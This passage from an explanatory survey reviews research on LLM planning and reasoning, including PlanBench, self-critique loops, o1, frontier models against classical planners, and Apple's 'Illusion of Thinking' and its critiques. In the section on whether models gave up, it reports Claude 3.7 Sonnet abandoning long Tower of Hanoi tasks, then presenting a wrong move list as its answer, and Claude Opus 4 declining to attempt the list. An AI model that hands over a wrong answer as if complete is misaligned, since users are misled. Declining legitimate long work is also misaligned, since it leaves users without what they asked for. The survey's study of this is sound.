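Every plan this loop produces is correct if the hard critics are reliable and have an accurate description of the actions. The loop can still fail to produce a plan if the model never proposes a good one. The model may also help write the description of the actions, translate plans into the format each critic needs, and act as a soft critic itself. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 had scored 0.7%, the loop raised the score about sixfold but still failed to plan most trips.

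Kambhampati and colleagues interpret three well-known methods in terms of this loop. Tree of Thoughts has a model propose and assess several possible next steps, and ReAct has it alternate between written reasoning and actions in an environment. Reflexion has a model write notes on its failures before trying again.

- They regard Tree of Thoughts as a way of producing varied prompts, which its designers set up separately for each problem. Any guarantee that the answer is right comes from an outside check. In its number puzzle, simple arithmetic can do the checking.
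- They argue that ReAct and Reflexion were tested on tasks where subgoals hardly interact or where mistakes are easy to undo. A simulator also tells the model what happened after each action, so it does part of a checker's job.

These objections accept the results and dispute only what they prove. A simulator's feedback is clearly outside help. But the description of Tree of Thoughts somewhat understates the model's role, because the search program relies on the model's judgment of which steps look promising as well as its ability to vary its guesses.

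### How much of the gain comes from asking again?

A model that receives feedback also gets more attempts. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) separated the effects of feedback and extra attempts using graph coloring problems on 100 networks with 10 to 17 points. In graph coloring, a solver gives each point in a network one of a few colors so that no two connected points match.

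GPT-4 colored 16 of the networks correctly at the first attempt. When it checked its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, the number of correct colorings fell to one. GPT-4 had produced a correct coloring for 40 networks at some point, but it didn't recognize any of them as correct. Almost every time, it claimed that two points of the same color were connected when they weren't, and replaced the answer.

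With a reliable checker, the score rose to nearly 40%. Having the checker list every error, rather than only mark the answer wrong, made no significant difference. GPT-4 also scored 40% when it gave 15 separate answers without feedback and the checker picked out a correct one if there was one.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, extended this to three more kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The figures are the percentages of problems GPT-4 solved, out of 100 of each kind.

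| Method | Graph coloring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Renamed Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 2 | 3 | 55 | 0 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 14 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
| Same question up to 15 times, checker stops | 40 | 28 | 68 | 9 |
| Same question up to 25 times, checker stops | 44 | 42 | 72 | 14 |
| Checker says only that the answer is wrong | 38 | 36 | 60 | 10 |
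| Checker reports the first error | 37 | 38 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker reports every error | 34 | not tested | 83 | 6 |

In graph coloring, asking the same question again accounts for the whole gain. In Blocksworld it accounts for about 60% of the gain, since repeating the question 15 times added 28 percentage points and reporting the first error added 47. The amount of feedback also mattered in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told its first error and 60% when told only that it was wrong. With 100 problems, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Stechly and colleagues write that the amount of feedback made very little difference, which is true of the other three columns but not of Blocksworld with GPT-4.

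A likely reason is that some error reports are more useful than others. A report that the hand can't pick up the red block because something is on top of it suggests a missing step. But if the report is that point 1 and point 7 are both red, the model still has to work out which color to use, and changing either point may cause another clash.

The table also shows that more attempts help only with some problems. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success on every Blocksworld problem, 15 independent attempts would solve practically all of them. GPT-4 solved 68%, so its chance of success must have been fairly high on some problems and close to zero on others, where the checker usually had no correct plan to select.

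### Can a model do the checking itself?

Kambhampati's essay cites his group's studies of planning and graph coloring as showing that a model performs worse when it checks its own answers. This is true for graph coloring, but in Blocksworld, GPT-4's score rose from 40% to 55% when it checked itself. Self-checking was worse only than using the external checker VAL, with which GPT-4 reached 88%.

In the same Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 wrong final plans. That figure exaggerates how poorly it detected errors, because the loop ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, and most of the wrong plans it caught never became final plans. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans to check, it approved 64 of the 345 wrong ones (19%) and rejected 15% of the correct ones. Users could still put little trust in its approval, because 38 of the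 92 plans it approved in the loop were wrong.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). On 600 PlanBench problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it checked its own plans, with a majority vote among five checks in each round. It reached 91.5% when an external validator gave the feedback instead. On a renamed version of the problems, self-checking raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the validator did. Since the validator is a perfect checker and didn't help any further, most of the remaining failures there must have come from not finding a plan.

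The instructions for checking accounted for most of the difference. The full instructions required the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the new state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of these instructions and measured the effect on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Instructions for checking | First plan correct | Final plan correct |
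|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, eight example checks, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| Full instructions only | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| No definitions of the actions | 56% | 74.4% |
| No definitions and no step-by-step procedure | 55.2% | 64% |
| A general request to verify the plan with a chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Asking the model in general terms to verify its plan achieved almost nothing. The full procedure worked because the model wrote out roughly the same checks that VAL performs. The earlier failures and the later success are compatible because the two groups used different models and asked for different kinds of checking. Bohnet and colleagues also put 16 solved problems in the planning prompt, while the Arizona State group had used one, so the 89.3% can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 55%. No external checker affected the answers during the test, but Bohnet's group used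 one beforehand to make sure the example checks were correct.

### What o1 changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on PlanBench for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for "large reasoning model". The table compares o1-preview with GPT-4. Neither model received a solved example or feedback.

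| 600 problems with three to five blocks | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 35% | 97.8% |
| Misleading names | 0.2% | 52.8% |
| Random names | 0% | 37.3% |

The random names were new, so o1-preview can't have seen those exact problems before. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models fail to plan whenever a problem lacks familiar words.

But o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each. Of 100 problems that no plan could solve, it identified 27 as impossible and produced a full plan that couldn't work for another 54.

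Adding a checker helped o1-preview too. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report that feedback from a reliable checker raised its score on the 110 longer problems to 98.2% within seven rounds. Its score on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The smaller o1-mini, with no checker, solved 96% of the group's older graph-coloring problems, on which GPT-4 had scored 16%.

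The Arizona State group described o1 as a new kind of model and kept its claim that ordinary language models can't plan. The distinction had some basis in o1's extra training, but OpenAI hadn't published the design, and the researchers said their account of how it worked was a guess. A reasoning model is still a language model, so a claim that covers only models without such training is much narrower than "LLMs can't plan".

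### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they updated in 2026 to include Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while some of the new Blocksworld problems have hundreds and need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

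The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and VAL only graded the plans. Three classical planners, run for comparison, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. In the scrambled version, random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Standard names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
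| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the standard problems and the best classical planner solved 65%. If failing a third of these problems meant that Gemini can't plan, the classical planners couldn't plan either. Gemini's lead is small and depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

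When the names were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer. Meaningful names evidently still help language models, but the best model now does almost as well without them. Gemini did write much longer chains of thought when the names were scrambled.

Random strings don't fully disguise a problem, because a model may still recognize its structure. In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight scrambled domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and it may have remembered useful strategies for them from its training. But if recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse on the four domains it never identified. After scrambling, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 141 to 134 on the domains it never identified and from 104 to 97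 on the others.

### Cost, guarantees and other kinds of planning

Language models are a much more expensive way to solve problems like these than classical planners. In 2024, running o1-preview on 100 PlanBench problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, while their planners each ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory.

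A classical planner returns either a valid plan or none, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 standard problems, and a user without the plan validator VAL might not know which. A checker is therefore valuable in practice, even for a model that can often plan without one.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro consistently found plans close to the shortest in Blocksworld and in an equivalent puzzle without blocks, on problems too large for the classical planners in that study. These plans were not guaranteed to be the shortest.

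Success in these domains doesn't extend to everything people call planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests planning in problems about topology, such as enclosing things. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% on the easy planning tasks, where people scored 99.9%, and 49.8% on the full core set. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that step-by-step reasoning commits a model too early to actions that look good locally. But they diagnosed this mainly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to find paths through a network of facts, so the diagnosis is weak evidence about the largest reasoning models.

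### Did later models refute "LLMs can't plan"?

In 2023, the same researchers reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems alone and about 88% with feedback from the external checker VAL. These results are compatible. The dispute is over whether a plan that a model finds with a checker counts as the model's own.

The claim that "LLMs cannot plan by themselves" was broader than a report on GPT-4 because it covered language models in general. Results from later models refuted it under conditions very close to those of the original tests. As in those tests, the prompt defined the actions, the model answered without tools or feedback, and the names could be meaningless. Corrêa and colleagues added a checklist, but their solved examples came from other domains and their problems were far harder.

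The main remaining difference is the long chain of thought. The Arizona State group had tried chain-of-thought prompts on GPT-4 and cited their failure as evidence that language models can't plan. It would therefore be inconsistent to defend the original claim by saying that a long chain of thought makes this a different test.

Kambhampati could also defend his position with a stricter meaning of "plan". He wrote that finding shortcuts isn't reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that the answer is correct. If planning requires that guarantee, language models still can't do it by themselves. But even a perfect score on PlanBench would not have met this standard, so the low scores were never the real objection. Most people can't guarantee that their plans are correct either, and in the 2023 study, a person's plan counted as a success whenever VAL accepted it.

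## Did reasoning models fail at hard puzzles, or run into the limits of the 2025 test?

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models could solve small versions of some well-known puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. They suggested that such models may be reaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics soon replied that the test was at fault, because some answers were too long for the models to write and some puzzles had no solution. The Apple team later revised the paper and responded to several of these points.

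In many of the earlier disputes, a model failed when it had to answer at once and did better with a chain of thought. Having to answer at once can't explain the failures in Apple's test, because the reasoning models could write tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. They distrusted published mathematics problems because models may have seen the answers in training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 one.

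| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs |
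| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one in a given order, with room for a third stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The Tower of Hanoi has by far the longest answers. To move n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves for one to five disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

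River Crossing has much shorter answers. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. The prompt included this solution for two pairs, where a1 and a2 are the actors and A1 and A2 are their agents:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | a2, A2 | a1, A1 | a2, A2 |
| 2, to the left | A2 | a1, A1, A2 | a2 |
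| 3, to the right | A1, A2 | a1 | a2, A1, A2 |
| 4, to the left | A1 | a1, A1 | a2, A2 |
| 5, to the right | a1, A1 | Nobody | Everyone |

A solver who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between moves, but River Crossing requires a search because a crossing that follows the rules may still lead to a dead end.

### How Apple ran the test

Shojaee and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 alongside its standard counterpart, V3. They also tested a smaller reasoning model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

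The prompt explained the rules, gave a small solved example and asked for the complete list of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a model had to write [3, 0, 2] to move disk 3 from the first peg to the third. A simulator carried out the moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The models had no tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

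Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size, with the temperature set to 1, so the software picked tokens partly at random. A model that scored zero out of 25 might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate were 10%, it would fail all 25 times in about 7% of such tests. But a run of zeros at several sizes in a row would be very unlikely at that rate.

### Accuracy collapse and shrinking thinking

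The results fell into three ranges. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, both kinds of model scored zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call an accuracy collapse. With five disks in the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode was almost perfect. With seven it scored less than 80%, and with eight it hardly ever succeeded, as Gary Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

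As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although they were still far below the output limit. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

The researchers also extracted the solutions from Claude's chains of thought and checked each one. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it usually tried wrong ones first, and beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed, it found no correct ones.

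The paper's appendix includes a transcript on the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, in which a model finds the three-move solution almost immediately and then goes over it six more times. Shojaee and colleagues present this as overthinking. The prompt may have been part of the cause, because the transcript contains repeated remarks that the goal description seems to leave out a disk.

Two further results surprised the team. First, accuracy didn't improve when they added the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as a short program outline, so that a model only had to follow it. It still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Second, the number of moves didn't predict which puzzles were hard. Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

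### A viral paper and a viral reply

The study attracted a lot of attention. Live Science's *AI reasoning models aren't as smart as they were cracked up* reported that the models "undergo total collapse" on complex tasks, and Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* reported concerns about "fundamental limitations". Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating". Willison (2025) was less impressed and compared the puzzles to the many trick questions that expose failings in language models, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

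The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), was a short comment dated June 10. It argued that the apparent collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, the Anthropic model that wrote most of the text. Alex Lawsen, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, later explained in a post that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke", and The Decoder described it similarly.

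The comment contained errors, but Kellogg also points out that it identified real problems with Apple's test. Its origin therefore doesn't settle whether its objections are correct. Others made some of the same objections independently and more carefully. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025) is the most useful of these critiques because its author, Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, repeated part of the experiment and read what the models wrote.

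### Was there room to write the answer?

The comment's main objection was that a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit within the output limit. In the first version, Opus and Lawsen estimated that an answer for n disks takes about 5 × (2^n − 1)^2 tokens. They squared the number of moves because they assumed a model had to write the whole sequence again at every step. They concluded that the limit allowed at most seven or eight disks, which is about where the models' accuracy collapsed.

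This estimate was wrong because Apple's prompt asked for one final list, not a new list at every step. The formula also doesn't give the stated result. With 64,000 tokens it allows only six disks, since seven would take about 80,600 tokens. But Claude solved many of the seven-disk puzzles within the 64,000-token limit.

In a corrected version of the comment, the estimate is 10 tokens per move, with each move written once:

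| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Fits within 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million | No |

The limit therefore rules out a correct answer for 13 or more disks. It may also rule one out for 12, because the prompt told models to write out complete lists when exploring solutions in their chain of thought. A model that wrote the list once there and once in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. According to Opus and Lawsen, o3-mini had a limit of 100,000 tokens, which is enough for a single list with 13 disks but not with 14.

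Most of the models collapsed before nine disks, as the corrected comment acknowledges. A list for eight disks takes only 4% of the 64,000 tokens, which leaves more than 60,000 for a chain of thought. So the objection is right about the largest puzzles, where a score of zero doesn't measure the model's ability, but it doesn't explain the collapse.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest puzzles and reported where the models went wrong. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at about move 40, about 400 tokens into the list. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that runs out of space leaves its list unfinished, but these models made mistakes near the beginning. The position of the first error varied a lot, however. In some runs a model got through more than 100 moves with eight disks, and in others it failed before move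 50 with 15.

The revised paper also deals with random sampling, since one unlucky pick can ruin a list of hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. The models still collapsed, so unlucky picks were not the main cause. (Small error rates can still add up over a long list when no picks are random.)

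### Did the models give up?

A model can also fail because it doesn't attempt the whole task. Opus and Lawsen cite a Twitter user's replication in which a model broke off its list of moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". They argue that Apple's automatic grading couldn't distinguish a model unable to solve a puzzle from one that declined to write out every move.

Chan found better evidence for this. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and give the correct general method. It then wrote a wrong list of moves without further reasoning. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list at all in Anthropic's chatbot app. Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, also found in his own tests that models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many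 to attempt.

This is a good explanation for much of the drop in thinking. A model that doesn't work through 511 moves has less to write than one that works through 127. Chan suggests that the behavior comes from training, which rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing code but not for writing out hundreds of steps of a procedure. If that's right, the shorter chains of thought on larger puzzles aren't evidence of a fundamental limit, because different training could change them. The revised paper doesn't answer this objection.

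Chan goes further and calls the behavior evidence of good judgment, which is only partly convincing. It is sensible to tell a user that a task is too long to do by hand and to provide the method. But Claude then gave a list in the requested format, and the list was wrong. A user who copied the final answer would have been worse off than if Claude had refused.

The objection doesn't fully explain the collapse. In Chan's reproduction, Claude gave up at nine or more disks, but in Apple's test it was already failing at eight. Thinking also shrank on the other puzzles, including River Crossing, where no answer is long enough to make a model give up. Chan looked closely only at the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and didn't offer this explanation for River Crossing.

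For the Tower of Hanoi with nine disks or more, some models may have been unable to produce the list of moves, and others may not have seriously tried. Apple's test didn't separate these two causes, so the scores for eight disks or fewer are better evidence of what the models could do.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The comment's most damaging objection was about River Crossing. Apple's original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These have no solution, because more than five pairs need a boat that holds at least four. The simulator nevertheless marked every answer as a failure, including any that correctly said the puzzle was impossible. Opus and Lawsen compare this to penalizing a program for correctly reporting that a logic problem has no solution.

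They are right that these scores were meaningless. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles from the revised paper but did not say outright that they were unsolvable. Including them was a serious mistake, and reading a few of the models' answers might have revealed it.

The comment also states that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but it gives no example of a model recognizing that a problem was unsolvable. The claim needs evidence because reasoning models of that period weren't good at this. OpenAI's o1-preview had identified only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems in the Arizona State group's test.

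The impossible puzzles don't account for all of the models' failures either, because the models had already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, which take up a tiny part of the output limit. This is the strongest point in Shojaee and colleagues' reply. In the original study, Claude typically made its first mistake after about four crossings.

Another transcript in the appendix shows such a mistake with only two pairs. The model correctly starts by sending a1 and A1 across and bringing A1 back. It then rejects these moves, claiming that a2 is now with A1 and without A2, although A2 is on the same bank. Later it repeats the two crossings and accepts them, but then breaks the rule by sending a2 and A2 across to join a1, whose own agent, A1, is on the starting bank. It then declares the puzzle solved. The model had plenty of space and wrote out every step, so it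 failed because it didn't keep track of who was where.

The wording of the puzzle also mattered. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models fail with three pairs because examples with more than two are scarce on the web. Chan replies that solutions for three pairs and a two-person boat are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, usually under the name "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". When Chan used one of those names instead of "actors and agents", the models did much better. Sometimes they gave the right final answer after failing to reach it in their chain of thought, which suggests that they had memorized it.

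As Chan acknowledges, this finding supports Apple's side more than the critics', because new names change neither the rules nor the solution. Chan mentions the finding in a footnote and gives no figures, but it resembles GPT-4's results on renamed Blocksworld problems.

### A program for 15 disks

Opus and Lawsen also reported a small experiment in which they asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, while a list of the 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. They concluded that this format restores performance.

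The comment's evidence is thin. It gives no success rates, and according to a footnote, there were too few trials for strong statistical conclusions. Only one of its four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was among those Apple tested, although the comment describes them all as the same models. The others were Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

The result is easy to believe, because the program is short and appears in many textbooks and web pages. A function that solves the puzzle for three disks also solves it for 15 when someone changes a single number, so we can learn little from the result about how hard the 15-disk puzzle is in particular.

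Asking for a program changes the task. Apple's test measured whether a model can carry out a known procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake. The Lua test measured whether a model knows the procedure and can write it as code, which a computer then runs.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had already separated finding a solution from following one by putting the method in the prompt. The models did no better, which surprised the researchers because finding a solution should take more computation. Chan's explanation is that the models had already learned the method, so the prompt added no new information. The program outline in the prompt was also recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by calling itself on smaller stacks. To follow it with eight disks, a model has to keep track of calls nested up to eight deep.

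Apple's experiment and the Lua program therefore both suggest that the models could produce a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't reliably carry it out move by move. The program is compatible with everything Apple measured, although critics offered it as a refutation.

The comment has a better argument about what makes a puzzle hard. Shojaee and colleagues compared puzzles by the number of moves in the shortest solution. Opus and Lawsen point out that a long solution may require no search, as in the Tower of Hanoi, while a short one may require a lot, as in River Crossing. This explains why a model can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail after four in River Crossing. However, the comment also assigns River Crossing and Blocks World to formal categories of difficulty without citing a source, and Chan considers at least the Blocks World classification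 plainly wrong.

### Is carrying out the steps part of reasoning?

After these corrections, the two sides agree on most of the results. The tested models became unreliable at listing Tower of Hanoi moves at around eight disks, and they failed at a solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Some could also write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi. The two sides still disagree mainly over whether errors in execution count as failures of reasoning.

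Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the argument was not that people have no limits. He pointed to the experiment in which the models only had to follow the steps, and said their written thoughts showed a process that is "not logical and intelligent". Marcus adds that Herb Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with an AI program in 1957, and that a general AI should combine human flexibility with the reliability of a computer. On this view, the tedium of a task does not excuse failing at it, because computers exist to do tedious tasks.

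Chan replies that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would write a script instead. He thinks the interesting kind of intelligence includes noticing that a program would work better and writing one. He also asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT can run code.

Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but says they fail for lack of memory, which computers have plenty of. He overlooks that a language model has no separate store in which it can update the position of each disk. It has to reconstruct the positions from the text so far or write them out again, which uses tokens. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, so their study can't show whether the models were worse than a careful person with a pencil and the same instructions.

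Marcus is right that users can't rely on such a model to carry out a long procedure by hand, and that success on a small version can give them false confidence. Someone who saw Claude solve five disks almost every time might reasonably expect it to solve eight. His point follows from Apple's results whatever caused the failures, because a user who asked for the full list of moves would have received a wrong one.

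The evidence for the paper's broader claim is much weaker. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, but conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity. The Tower of Hanoi results can't support that conclusion, because a model can know a general method and still make a mistake while applying it for 255 steps. River Crossing supports it better, because the models had to find the solution themselves and the answer was short. But failures on one kind of puzzle by a few models from early 2025 can't show that a limit is fundamental.

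## What happened when later studies changed one condition of the puzzle test at a time?

In Apple's test, a model that failed at the Tower of Hanoi might have lacked the method, lost track of the disks, or stopped because the answer was so long. Later researchers tried to separate these explanations by keeping most of the test and changing one condition, such as how many moves a model writes at a time. The comparisons are rough, because most of these researchers also used different models from the ones Apple tested, and some used a different task.

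### Only puzzles that have a solution

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) ran the River Crossing test on Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out the impossible puzzles. A two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across the river, while a four-seat boat can get any number across. The researchers tried between 2 and 100 pairs, with ten attempts at each setting.

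Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and it had little trouble with two-seat boats. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where it also wrote the most tokens.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the solver only has to find a simple pattern and repeat it. With four seats, two whole pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, until all 100 pairs are across after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule about other people's agents never matters. With five pairs and three seats, the pairs have to split up, and most ways of splitting them break the rule. The results therefore support Opus and Lawsen's argument that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

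In their explanation, the researchers wrongly write that puzzles with three seats become easier again with more than five pairs. Those puzzles are impossible, and the researchers had left them out.

### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves is too long. They asked Gemini for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, close to where the models Apple tested had failed. No single answer was long, so the output limit can't explain these failures. But Gemini wrote less per request on the largest puzzles, so it may have put less effort into them.

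The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, with problems starting at four disks. The two copies usually made legal moves, but they went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had software keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.1 made one move through a tool, saw the new position and chose the next move. The software blocked illegal moves, and the prompt included every earlier move. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution in one answer. Those single answers never reached their 30,000-token limit, but the models' accuracy still collapsed by eight disks.

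The models that moved one disk at a time got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to an earlier position, they repeated a sequence of moves they had already played from there about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning consists largely of following fixed patterns.

That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with two models, one puzzle and a single run at each setting. Moving one disk at a time also makes the puzzle harder in one respect. A solver that writes out the whole solution can follow the pattern from the beginning, but one that sees a position halfway through has to work out which part of the pattern comes next. The researchers don't mention giving the models a rule for this.

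### How accurate does each move have to be?

A long task can defeat a model that is very good at each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors on different steps are independent, and that one error ruins the whole task. The chance of getting t steps right in a row is then p^t. The horizon H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s:

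p^H = s, so H × ln(p) = ln(s), and H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Solving the puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves. For an even chance of getting them all right, the per-move accuracy p has to be 0.5^(1/255), or about 99.73%, which is one error in roughly 370 moves. The table also shows that raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, an improvement that tests with short answers can hide.

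The formula explains only part of the collapse in Apple's test. Claude scored just under 80% with seven disks. Suppose the true figure was 75%. Eight disks take about twice as many moves, so the formula predicts a score of about 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. But Claude almost never succeeded with eight disks, so it must have made more errors per move on the longer puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors in a model's attention mechanism build up over a long task until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If that second number is 2, the formula for a task of length c simplifies to:

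accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

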